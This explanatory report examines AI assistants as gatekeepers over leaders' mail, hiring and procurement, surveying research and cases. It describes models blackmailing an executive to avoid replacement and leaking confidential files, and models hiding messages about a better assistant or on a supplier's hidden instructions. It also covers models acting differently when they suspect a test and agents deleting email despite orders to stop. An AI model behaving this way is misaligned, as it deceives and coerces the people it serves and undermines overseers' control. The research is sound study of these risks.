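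An AI assistant might fail to show a minister a letter from a town's mayor for different reasons. It may have a consistent bias, such as ranking plainly written letters below polished ones, whoever sends them. It may be obeying a hidden instruction from the company that supplies it, such as to hold back complaints about hospitals. Or it may be protecting its own position, because the letter recommended a different assistant. The minister doesn't know about the letter in any of these cases, but different parties benefit. Bias helps anyone who writes in the right style, and obedience gives power to whoever wrote the instruction. Only an assistant that protects its own position is using its control over access to seek power for itself.

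The assistant may also have made a mistake. In one failed run in *EmailBench* (2026), a test of office email tasks, an AI agent (a system that uses software tools by itself) moved messages between folders and then kept listing the inbox's contents until it ran out of steps.

### Blackmail at Summit Bridge

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) is the best-known test of how a model behaves when its position is under threat. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested 16 models from several developers. Each played "Alex", an assistant that read all the email of a fictional company, Summit Bridge, and could send messages without anyone's approval. Its instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests. The emails showed that the company was taking a more global direction, and that a new executive, Kyle Johnson, would shut Alex down later that day and replace it with a system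 with the opposite aims. They also showed that Johnson was having an affair.

Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Johnson in 96 of 100 runs, although nothing in the instructions told the models to threaten anyone. Anthropic also tested the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals separately. In the version with only a threat, the model had no assigned goal, and the emails said that its replacement had the same priorities and performed better. In the version with only a conflict, Alex's job was safe, but a rival company that shared Alex's goal asked it for confidential blueprints. The table gives the results for ten of the models, in runs out of 100.

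| Model | Blackmail, with both threat and conflict | Blackmail, with threat only | Leaked blueprints, with conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 73 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87 | 63 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 99 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80 | 51 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 | 4 |
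| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | 44 |

GPT-4.1 never blackmailed Johnson just to avoid replacement, but it leaked the blueprints almost every time to serve its assigned goal. This looks more like following an instruction too far than trying to keep its position. Claude Opus 4 is the clearest case of a model acting to avoid replacement when nothing else seemed to be at stake.

Even that result does not prove a desire to survive. Some models reasoned that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Others doubted that the new system really had the same priorities. Anthropic suspected that the cause was a mixture of faulty reasoning, distrust of the set-up and some desire for self-preservation.

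Without a threat or a conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and only Llama 4 Maverick leaked documents, once. Leaking also depended on the model's goal. Claude Opus 4 leaked documents in 84 per cent of runs when its goal was to promote individual autonomy, and in 2 per cent when its goal was to put ethical principles first.

Direct orders reduced harmful behaviour but did not stop it. Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage and not to disclose confidential information to outsiders. When the model faced both a threat and a conflict, these orders reduced blackmail from 96 to 37 per cent and leaks from 96 to 75 per cent.

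### How contrived was the scenario?

Anthropic deliberately left the models few other options. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that any successor would make the same decision. The researchers also repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often. The 96 per cent figure therefore comes from a scenario they chose partly because it produced high figures, and it does not estimate how often an office assistant would resort to blackmail. Anthropic said it knew of no such case in actual use.

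The objection is weaker for the other developers' models, because Anthropic had not adjusted the prompts to them and most still blackmailed Johnson at high rates. But small changes to the prompt could matter, as Llama 4 Maverick's blackmail rate rose from zero to 12 per cent after a short addition.

Anthropic also acknowledged that it had put the important facts close together, which may have encouraged the models to use them all, as if the affair were a clue in a story. A real assistant would have to find the affair among thousands of dull messages. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) includes a similar dilemma, and in one version the model must open the mail itself. In one run of that version, the model listed the inbox, opened an unrelated message and finished without discovering the conflict. In another version, where a note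 named the harmful action, a model sent out confidential files in its first step. These are single runs, so they show only that the way a model receives information can matter.

Alex had the access of a well-placed private secretary, but the scenario tested how Alex would use a secret more than how it would control the mail. Johnson would learn of the threat as soon as he read it. A gatekeeper is more likely to delay a message or slant a summary, and the leader may never find out.

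The models in the table are also well behind those in use in late 2026, and the evidence on newer models comes mostly from different tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that two later Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research. But Mythos Preview continued sabotage already under way about twice as often as the earlier Opus 4.6.

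### Résumés in the recruiter's own style

A model that screens applicants can influence who gets a job even when nothing threatens its position and nobody has asked it to favour a candidate. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether models prefer résumés they wrote themselves. They used 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before AI writing tools were common. They removed each opening summary and had a model write a new one from the rest of the résumé. The model then chose the stronger of the two summaries.

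Eight of the nine models preferred their own summaries to human ones. Xu and colleagues measured this bias as the gap between a model's chance of choosing its own summary and its chance of choosing the human one. After they allowed for differences in length, tone, wording and content, the gap for GPT-4o was 82 percentage points, so it would choose its own summary about 91 per cent of the time and the human one 9 per cent. The five larger models had gaps of between 67 and 82 points, and two of the smaller ones had gaps of 28 and 12 points.

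Quality does not seem to explain all of the models' preference for their own summaries. The researchers asked 18 people, a small sample, to judge 30 pairs each. Three large models tended to choose their own summaries even in pairs where these judges had preferred the person's version. A recruiter would normally also see an applicant's experience and qualifications, which should make the style of the summary matter less.

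Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting for interviews in 24 occupations, with 30 rounds for each. In every round, the model chose four of ten résumés. These came from five people, each with one version containing the human summary and one containing the model's own. Versions with the model's summary were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be chosen than those with the human summary, depending on the occupation. The gap was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. As with the secretary's list of three clients, an employer could interview everyone on the list fairly without noticing that the model had favoured its own summaries.

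The researchers tried two ways to reduce the bias. They told the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text, and, separately, they let two small models vote alongside it. The table shows the remaining bias in percentage points.

| | GPT-4o | LLaMA 3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 82 | 79 | 72 |
| Instruction to ignore the source | 61 | 30 | 60 |
| Vote with two small models | 30 | 23 | 29 |

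The vote looks much better, but most of the improvement may come from noise. If the two small models chose at random, they would outvote the large one a quarter of the time, which alone would halve the bias. GPT-4o's figure would fall from 82 to 41 points without any model judging the summaries more fairly. Such a panel would also be worse at recognising real differences between candidates.

### A shared taste for AI-written text

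In Xu's simulation, every AI-written summary came from the same model that judged it, so the simulation cannot show whether an applicant needs to use the employer's model or would do just as well with any other.

A study by Laurito, Davis and colleagues, which first appeared as *AI-AI Bias* (2024) and was published in the journal PNAS in 2025, had five models choose between human and AI-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 academic papers and 250 films. The same five models had written the AI versions. On average, the models chose the AI-written text for about 78 per cent of the products, 61 per cent of the papers and 63 per cent of the films. Human judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions only 36 per cent of the time, while the models chose them between 77 and 95 per cent of the time. Laurito and colleagues warned that AI systems making economic decisions might come to discriminate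 against humans in general.

Every model judged the work of all five, so we can also use the data to test whether each one favoured its own writing. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed 21,828 of these choices. Models chose their own work only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from how attractive each writer's text was and how much each judge favoured AI-written text in general. That difference could easily be due to chance. The study was large enough that it would almost certainly have detected a preference of five points, but it could have missed a much smaller one.

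In Xu's comparisons between models, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12 points, after allowing for quality, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. When the researchers used people's judgements as the standard of quality, no model showed a clear preference for its own work over another model's.

The bias against human writing is therefore much better established than models' favouritism towards their own work. That bias would help applicants who use AI, whichever company supplies it. Nothing in these experiments suggests that the models were trying to gain anything. Research that Żatuchin reviews suggests a simpler explanation, that models give higher scores to text they can easily predict. When one team rewrote both answers in the same style, models' preference for their own fell by a third to a half. A recruiter could do the same with summaries.

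The order of the options also affected the models' choices. Llama 3.1 70B chose the first text 92 per cent of the time in one set of product descriptions, and GPT-3.5 chose the second about nine times in ten in one set of film summaries. These are older models, but whoever arranged the options could have influenced both of them without changing the text. Researchers usually deal with this by showing each pair in both orders or by randomising the order, and an employer would have to remember to do the same.

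### Burying messages on instruction

An assistant can also slant what its user sees on someone else's instructions. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) gave six models an inbox of 20 messages and a description of what its owner, a product manager, wanted to see. The model could forward each message, flag it as urgent, draft a reply or archive it. The system prompt, which the owner could not see, said that messages on one topic, either billing complaints or a competitor's product, would count against the model's performance.

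The researchers measured how much more often a model wrongly withheld messages on that topic than other messages the owner should have seen. They also varied the rest of the prompt, from forbidding manipulation to openly permitting it. Each model sorted 36 inboxes under each wording.

When the prompt permitted manipulation, four models buried target messages more often than other messages. The difference ranged from 25 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 72 for Llama 3.3 70B, with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 in between. Claude Opus 4.7 buried almost nothing under any wording. GPT-5.5 buried target messages about 6 points more often under a milder "selfish" wording, but not when manipulation was openly permitted. When the prompt forbade manipulation, the difference stayed below 6 points for five of the models. It was still about 20 points for Llama 3.3 70B, which has the oldest design and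 is the only one not trained to reason at length before answering.

This is mostly evidence that the models obey instructions. They had no position of their own to protect beyond a score mentioned in the prompt, and giving them permission changed their behaviour more than the wording about performance did. Any power would belong to the company that wrote the prompt. The product manager would be in much the same situation as Funk, the minister who waited days to see Hitler, and would not know who had withheld the messages, or even that there were any.

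Zaman and colleagues point out that companies do not normally give assistants such open permission to manipulate. They used only six handwritten inboxes and one version of each wording, so different phrasing might change the figures considerably.

The researchers also had five AI agents rate four candidates on a scale of 0 to 20. One agent had a private connection to a candidate. When permitted to manipulate, Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the candidate it was connected to 19.7 points above comparable candidates. Across the six models, the size of the bias depended most on how much help the favoured candidate needed.

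A model's behaviour on one task poorly predicted its behaviour on another. The researchers ranked the models on five tasks, and the average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Claude Opus 4.7, which had buried almost no email, ranked in the middle of the group on the committee task. An employer therefore could not safely choose an AI recruiter based on how well it had sorted mail in a test.

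### Hiding news of a better assistant

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), by Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, describes a less dramatic version of the Summit Bridge dilemma that is closer to how gatekeepers usually work. Models decided, one email at a time, whether a user should read or ignore each message. In the third email, the user's colleague recommended replacing the email assistant with a better one. In a comparison version, the colleague recommended replacing the user's assistant for Slack, a workplace chat service.

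A model biased against product recommendations in general would tell the user to ignore both. A model that hid the news about email assistants more often was treating a message about its own replacement differently. The researchers counted any difference in that direction as specification gaming, which means scoring well in a way the developer or user did not intend. They counted differences in the opposite direction as zero, so chance alone could give a model a small positive score.

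The email task was one of eight, which also included coding, sales and customer service. All the models gamed at least some of the time in most of the tasks. Grok 4 did so most often overall, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. These averages are a poor guide to how often a particular model hides mail, especially if behaviour varies between tasks as much as Zaman and colleagues found.

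The study gives a reason a model might protect its position without having anything like ambition. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after training that rewards them for reaching correct answers through reasoning, and found that gaming was 32 to 170 per cent more common afterwards. A model that has learned to seek high scores might hide a message that makes it look bad, much as it might invent a summary of a missing article to complete a task. The user would miss the message whatever the model's motive. Telling models not to use the particular trick reduced gaming in most of them but did not eliminate it.

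### Models that suspect a test

Models can behave differently when they think they are in a test, which makes all these results harder to apply to real offices. Anthropic examined this in 2025 by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether the blackmail scenario was real. The model stated that it was in a test in 64.8 per cent of 500 runs and that the situation was real in 21.4 per cent. It blackmailed Johnson in 6.5 per cent of the runs it called a test and in 55.1 per cent of those it called real.

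If the model acted on its stated beliefs about whether the scenario was real, tests could make it look safer than it was. But its statements may not have reflected what it was acting on. Anthropic also did not assign the beliefs at random, so something in a particular run might have led the model both to call the scenario real and to choose blackmail.

The same doubt applies to good results for later models. UK AISI could not rule out that Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 behaved differently in its sabotage tests because they detected they were being tested.

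Anthropic audited a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, examining its internal activity as well as its words. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, the model's awareness of being tested appeared to have affected a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent Claude models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objected that the company had said little about how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for the effect of this awareness.

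Models can also mistake real life for a test. During a UK AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it believes nothing is real. By that standard, the contrived setting at Summit Bridge does not excuse the blackmail, though it leaves the real-world rate unknown.

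Monitoring assistants at work would avoid some of these problems, but that is becoming harder too. Companies often use one AI model to check another's actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make such checks possible were weakening, some faster than expected. The inbox tests also study one assistant at a time, but METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in August 2026 that agents had communicated with one another without permission.

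The tests are also short. A model in Zaman's experiment sorted 20 messages, whereas Poskrebyshev controlled access to Stalin for more than twenty years. An experiment on appointments would need to run for much longer to test whether a model that recommends people for posts later favours those who have proved useful to it.

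## AI systems now used for scheduling, triage and hiring

AI assistants already sort executives' mail, manage their calendars and rank job applicants. Owners who have described their assistants usually approve anything important before it is sent, but some assistants send routine messages on their own, and at least one puts off people who want a meeting. In hiring, the main dispute is whether software that ranks applicants effectively makes the hiring decision, which a federal court in California has yet to settle.

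Most accounts of AI executive assistants come from people who built their own and are pleased with them. They are good evidence of what an assistant may do, but weak evidence of how often it makes mistakes.

### Nine mail accounts and a guarded calendar

*I gave my AI agents a chief-of-staff job description*, by Rajiv, is one of the fullest accounts. He has published the workflow as open-source software but keeps the names of his boss, colleagues and family in a private file.

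The assistant reads mail from nine accounts. When it works in a client's workspace, it can access only that client's accounts. It stops if it does not recognise the workspace's name, because a mistyped name could otherwise lead it to check no accounts and report that everything was in order.

Each evening the assistant reviews the next working day, checking whether every meeting is real, answered, prepared for and physically possible, and whether the day exceeds limits that Rajiv has set. It also fills open time with "holds" to prevent short-notice bookings. The holds expire automatically, and the assistant may release only those it created. People on a VIP list get through, while everyone else receives what Rajiv calls "a warm proposal for a later slot". The assistant is therefore controlling access, though Rajiv decided in advance who counts as a VIP.

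The assistant's permissions depend on who will read the message. It can draft a note telling Rajiv's boss or chief executive that he will be away, but Rajiv always sends it himself, and the software rejects any configuration that would let the assistant send it. *My AI executive assistant writes in its own voice*, a second article by Rajiv, describes two assistants. Ragbot handles scheduling, routing and status notes without his review, under a standing instruction. It may not give his opinions, make commitments, criticise anyone or deal with a sensitive relationship. Ragenie drafts messages in his name, and he reads every word of them.

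The assistants have also influenced their own rules. Rajiv had planned to tell executives' assistants about an absence before he told the executives. His own assistant pointed out that his boss might then hear the news from someone else, and together they worked out a rule to prevent this. Ragbot once told a leadership team that two Monday meetings should go ahead without Rajiv, referring to him in the third person although his rules required the first. Rajiv decided that Ragbot's version was better and changed the rules. He also concluded that he could safely let it send more routine mail on its own, because a mistake in Ragbot's voice would not be read as Rajiv's words.

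Both changes concerned etiquette, and Rajiv made them because he found them sensible. But human aides can gain discretion in the same way, as Haldeman did under Nixon.

Rajiv promises to read every reply to Ragbot's messages. He would then see a complaint from someone whose meeting had moved, but he might not learn of the disappointment of someone who took the later slot or gave up. He does not say how many people the assistant put off. He tested the absence notices with only five messages to his trainer and family, and he read and sent each one himself.

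### What other owners allow

A simpler kind of assistant only reports information. In *The gateway drug for AI at work*, by Greg and Taylor, Taylor describes a Claude agent that scans Slack, email, the calendar, a task list and meeting transcripts every weekday morning, then delivers a briefing on the day's schedule, the decisions to make and the people waiting for an answer. Taylor told it to prioritize preparation for calls with clients and Greg over recurring one-to-one meetings. When the company was raising money, the agent prioritized anything from potential investors.

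The briefing is meant to replace 20 to 30 minutes of scanning each morning, so a message it omits may wait a long time, even though Taylor can still open the inbox. The agent does not refuse anyone a meeting, but an employee who sees Taylor only at a weekly one-to-one starts lower in the ranking than a client. Taylor chose that order but may not notice how it affects a particular employee.

The owner has to approve the agent's access to each connected service during the first run. If the owner skips this step, the scheduled run fails without warning. Someone who relies on the briefing could take its absence to mean that nothing urgent has happened.

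zachpan, in *After Reviewing Five Agentic Chief of Staff Systems*, compares several assistants that founders and executives have described in public. Eric Siu, who runs the marketing company Single Grain, has four agents for sales, operations, hiring and content. Overnight they draft emails and score job candidates, and a fifth agent combines the results into one message. Nothing leaves the company without Siu's approval. On a morning presented as typical, he approved three items and rejected two, in four minutes altogether.

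Siu rejected 40 per cent of the items, so he was evidently not approving everything automatically. But he spent an average of 48 seconds per item and saw only what the fifth agent had sent him. His approval rule stops an agent from emailing a candidate without permission, but it does not show him candidates whom the hiring agent scored too low to mention. Siu counts about four bad outputs from the system each week, though his count can include only those that somebody noticed.

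Ryan Sarver, an investor at the venture capital firm Redpoint, uses an AI assistant called Stella that keeps a file on important people, current projects and past decisions. Stella edits this file itself and reads it at the start of every session, so its earlier judgements about who matters shape its later ones, although Sarver reviews possible changes to the system each Sunday. He uses Stella to track more than 100 investors in his fund, but decides himself how much effort each is worth.

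At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is developing an AI agent to fetch information that would otherwise pass through several layers of managers. It could weaken those managers as gatekeepers by letting him bypass them, much as Stalin bypassed senior officials by summoning their juniors to check on them. Zuckerberg would also become more dependent on the agent and the staff who maintain it.

zachpan concludes that AI can take over the management of information and should leave judgement to people. The division is less clear than that, because zachpan counts filtering email as information management but deciding whether something should reach the chief executive as judgement. For a leader with 300 requests and ten free slots, these are the same task.

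### Acting without permission

AI agents can lose an instruction to ask before acting. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, told an agent to take no action in her inbox without asking. According to zachpan's account, it worked well at first. When she gave it her real inbox, with thousands of messages, it ran short of working memory and condensed the earlier conversation, losing her instruction. The agent began deleting emails and continued despite her orders to stop.

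In March 2026 another agent at Meta posted an analysis to an internal forum without authorisation. The analysis was wrong, and an employee who followed it exposed sensitive company and user data for nearly two hours to engineers who should not have seen it.

Neither agent seems to have gained anything, and zachpan blames the way people had set them up. Yue's instruction existed only in a conversation, whereas Rajiv's software blocks certain messages regardless of what the assistant remembers. An owner who wants to limit such a gatekeeper needs a software block like Rajiv's, though a block on sending or deleting messages would not stop an assistant from leaving one out of a summary.

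### Software that ranks applicants

AI is common in recruitment, but it is less clear how many employers let it choose candidates. Seven in ten companies use AI in recruitment and other personnel work, according to a report by HireVue, which sells hiring software, cited in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. Even if the figure is right, it could include companies that use AI only to write job advertisements.

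Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes court filings by Workday, another large supplier. It reports that more than 11,500 organisations use the company's software. Three features are in dispute. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits the post, and the third finds past applicants whom a recruiter might want to consider again. Each customer decides whether to switch them on. Of the employers mentioned in applicants' statements to the court, 112, or about 18 per cent, had enabled at least one feature, and nearly 500 had not. These employers are not a random sample, and some of the 500 may screen applicants with another company's product.

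Vendors stress that people can overrule the software. A Workday spokesperson told ITPro that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". How much control they have in practice depends on which applicants their recruiters see. Suppose software ranks 400 applicants, and a recruiter reads the top 20 and rejects half of them. She looks fairly independent because she has overruled the software on 10 of the 20 people it recommended, but she has not overruled it on any of the other 380. A useful measure of human control would have to include how often recruiters interview applicants with low scores.

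Errors in such rankings can also be systematic. Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool in 2018, while still testing it, after finding that it consistently filtered out women's résumés. The preference for AI-written résumés that Xu and colleagues found in the laboratory could similarly disadvantage people who write their own, but showing that it does would require data from real employers.

### Mobley v. Workday

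Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, sued Workday in 2023. He said employers using its software had rejected him between 80 and 100 times. The legal question resembles the one historians ask about gatekeepers, because Mobley was not applying for jobs at Workday itself. The company says it was "a software vendor that made none of the decisions".

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley's case against Workday go ahead. Bloomberg Government's *Workday Loses Bid to Toss Bias Claims Over AI Hiring Tools* (2024) reports that she found he had plausibly alleged that Workday acted as the employers' agent, which would bring it under federal discrimination law. She also let him argue that the tools had a *disparate impact*, meaning that they put a protected group at a disadvantage whether or not anyone intended it. She dismissed his claim that the discrimination was deliberate.

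In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim against Workday, and more than 15,000 have done so. Workday argued early in 2026 that the age law protects employees, but not applicants, from disparate impact, HR Dive reported. The claim was still before the court in November. In June 2026 Lin also allowed a claim that the software screens people out through indirect signs of illness or disability, such as gaps in employment.

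On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to break up the age group and to refuse the wider classes that the applicants want for race, sex, age and disability. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. Workday argues that no evidence shows its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. It adds that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, whether or not the employer had enabled the features.

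The second argument is weaker than it sounds. Most applicants for most jobs fail, so some will report rejections from both kinds of employer even if the software makes rejection much more likely. Only a comparison of rejection rates could show a difference. The applicants' evidence also has gaps. The data they obtained from Workday did not include age, so their expert could not analyse it, and the expert gave no opinion on causation. Earlier in the case, according to HR Dive, they pointed to hundreds of quick rejections, some at hours when people were unlikely to be working. That suggests automation, but a simple rule rejecting applicants without a required licence could produce the same pattern.

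A private lawsuit matters more because federal regulators have done little. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the discrimination laws, supported Mobley in 2024. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, the EEOC relied on guidance that it later deleted, and President Trump ordered the agency in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that before that order, the agency had never brought its own case over an employer's use of AI.

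Some states and cities have acted instead. Since 1 October 2026, employers in Connecticut cannot defend themselves against a discrimination claim by blaming AI (Mills 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). New York City can fine employers up to $1,500 a day for each violation of its law on hiring software, but state auditors found fault with the city's enforcement in December 2025.

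### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act treats many employment systems as *high-risk*, which means that companies may sell and use them but must meet extra requirements. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* describes the test as whether a system has a material influence on the decision, even if a person formally makes it. This is close to Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority. The European Commission's *Employment* page applies the test to a series of examples, including these:

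| Use of AI | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Ranking CVs, with recruiters free to override the result | High-risk |
| Searching websites and databases for candidates | High-risk |
| Giving applicants a risk score after a background check | High-risk |
| Assigning people who have passed a civil service exam to posts | High-risk |
| Sharing out a law firm's cases according to associates' past behaviour | High-risk |
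| Confirming that an applicant holds a professional licence | Exempt |
| Putting CVs into a database that recruiters can search | Exempt |
| Scheduling interviews by mutual availability | Exempt |

The Commission uses these examples to explain the law, so they show what officials expect to happen rather than how many employers have such systems. In the civil service example, candidates can appeal, but the administration relies on the software's list, which is decisive in practice.

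The EU AI Act's rules cover power over appointments much better than control of access to leaders. An assistant that decides which employees get half an hour with the chief executive appears to fall outside the employment category, unless it also evaluates them or allocates their work. According to *Recital 57*, AI systems used in employment are high-risk because they can affect people's careers, livelihoods and rights as workers. The employment rules therefore protect applicants and employees, but do little for an executive whose own assistant might mislead him.

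Most of the requirements are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for employment systems. A system already in use by that date will have to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A private employer could therefore install a ranking tool in November 2027 and use it without complying for as long as its design stayed much the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) attributes the delay partly to the difficulty of preparing technical standards.

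### Albania's AI minister

The best-known government use of AI is Diella, which Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented as a minister in September 2025. Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on the state's online services site, according to Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister*. Pérez (2026) reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* that the National Agency for Information Society built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Rama promised that Diella would make public procurement "100 percent free of corruption".

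Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over 18, so Diella's appointment is widely seen as symbolic, according to Akin. *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) reports that the avatar replied, in a speech to parliament, that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told the German broadcaster DW that the appointment was a political distraction that had the opposition debating an avatar instead of the government's programme.

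Diella's role in procurement is harder to establish. Kalemi (2026), in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, reported for the public broadcaster that on 17 November 2026 Diella presented a new system in which a central purchasing body will plan and carry out purchases for ministries. In the government's account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said that technology would support every step while people continued to make the decisions. Abc News, in the headline of *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike*, its article on the same event, reported him as saying that everything passes through Diella.

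Both statements could be true. Diella would then be in much the same position as a private secretary, unable to award a contract but handling every tender. It would have little influence if it only checked whether bidders had attached the right certificate, but could have a great deal if it scored bids or decided which ones looked suspicious.

Any such influence might belong mainly to the people who run the system. In September 2026 the agency that built Diella was under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Corruption could also enter the system without anyone tampering with the software. Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, warns that a model trained on past contracts would learn to favor the companies that had won them corruptly, and would make their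 success look legitimate.

Rama's government also planned to give each of 83 members of parliament an AI assistant by the end of 2026. McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* lists the assistants' intended functions, including briefing members on sessions they missed and suggesting responses in debates. Members who relied on these briefings would learn what had happened in parliament from software supplied by the government they are supposed to check.

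### People who never got through

The evidence on all these systems is weakest about the people they turned away. In the Workday case, the US District Court for the Northern District of California needed to identify the applicants the software might have scored. Publishing a list of Workday's customers could have harmed the company, so the court's *Notice of Tentative Ruling* proposed that applicants enter the employers' names. An applicant for 200 jobs might remember most of the employers, but would not know which of them had used the AI features or whether anyone had read the application.

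An employer is better placed to see whether low scores usually end an application, if it keeps each applicant's score and records what the recruiter did next. It would still not know how the rejected applicants would have performed, because it never hired them.

Executives may have even less evidence for judging an assistant, because a good one and a bad one both produce a short list of messages and a calendar with some free time in it. An executive will probably hear about a mistake if it affects a board member who has his phone number, but a stranger with a useful warning may just stop writing. An executive who judges an assistant by complaints will therefore think it most reliable with the people who have no other way to reach him.

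## Whether an AI system could hold a comparable position

An AI assistant that sorts a leader's mail can already change some of the leader's decisions, much as a private secretary can. It is far less certain that an assistant could keep that influence once the leader wanted it back, as Stalin did and Bormann probably could not have. The most worrying published arguments are about people using AI to take power, and governments coming to depend on AI without anyone planning it. The best counter-argument is that owners can inspect and replace software, but they first have to notice a reason to.

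### The argument in five steps

The argument from history runs as follows:

1. An organisation gives an AI system a gatekeeper's work.
2. The leader comes to rely on the system and looks less at other sources.
3. The system's aims, or those of whoever controls it, differ from the leader's.
4. Its small choices add up in one direction.
5. Taking the work away from it becomes costly.

An AI system whose aims differ from a leader's can steer decisions as soon as the leader relies on it. To keep that influence against the leader's wishes, the effects of its choices would also have to accumulate, and removing it would have to be disruptive. If each step had a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all of them happening would be about 17 per cent. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and the evidence for some steps is much stronger than for others.

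AI already sorts mail and drafts replies for some executives, usually under rules about what it may send, and some of them want to go much further. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, imagines removing middle management so that all 6,000 employees report to him through an AI intermediary, according to *Hail the Hollow AI Caesar*, a critical commentary from Advocates for Self-Government. Reading one report a week from each employee, at two minutes per report, would take Dorsey 200 hours a week, so he would have to depend on the intermediary's summaries. The commentary points out that W. L. Gore, the maker of Gore-Tex, managed without a hierarchy decades before AI.

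Many executives still want a person in the role. Manolache, an executive interviewed by Fortune (2026), thought AI could not replace her assistant, who uses it for notes and meeting preparation but makes the judgement calls herself. An assistant like this may also notice when the software leaves something out.

There is less evidence that leaders rely on AI. Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, said in August 2025 that he often used AI for a second opinion, for example to ask whether he should think the complete opposite. A commentary in The Washington Times (2025) called this outsourcing part of his decision-making. But a second opinion gives a leader something to compare with his officials' advice, which weakens gatekeepers. The practice would become a worry if he stopped asking the officials, or if they were writing their advice with the same chatbot.

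Outsiders can rarely tell which of these is happening. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that a judge may be free to consult AI on an opinion without telling anyone. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* acknowledged that limited access to information had restricted its work, although the three governments it examined list AI projects in public registers. A register can show that a ministry has a chatbot, but not how often the minister rejects its suggestions.

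An AI system's aims could differ from the leader's. In tests, some models have protected their own position and others have buried messages on a supplier's instructions. Its aims could also be the leader's own. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that AI will strengthen American presidents at the expense of the officials below them. As a junior lawyer in the Justice Department, he found that civil servants had great freedom in practice, because nobody can supervise millions of employees. He suggests that AI could act as a "cognitive proxy", carrying the president's preferences into decisions throughout the government.

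If he is right, AI would shift power from many human gatekeepers to the leader. Staff would still have to describe the president's preferences to the system and update the description, and they could add preferences of their own, as Sergio Gor may have done at the personnel office. Rozenshtein also warns that a president's AI systems might soon assess threats and decide what counts as an emergency. Those systems would then have agenda control over the president.

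Choices about whom to appoint or admit add up to influence only if they favour the same side and their effects last. An assistant that wrongly turns away an opponent of a hospital closure on Monday and a supporter on Tuesday does little to change policy. Appointments to office can add up in this way, but a half-hour meeting is soon over. An assistant that keeps notes on people could make the effects of its choices last longer, even if it had no aim. Someone it turned away this month would have no useful meeting on file next month, and might be given lower priority as a result.

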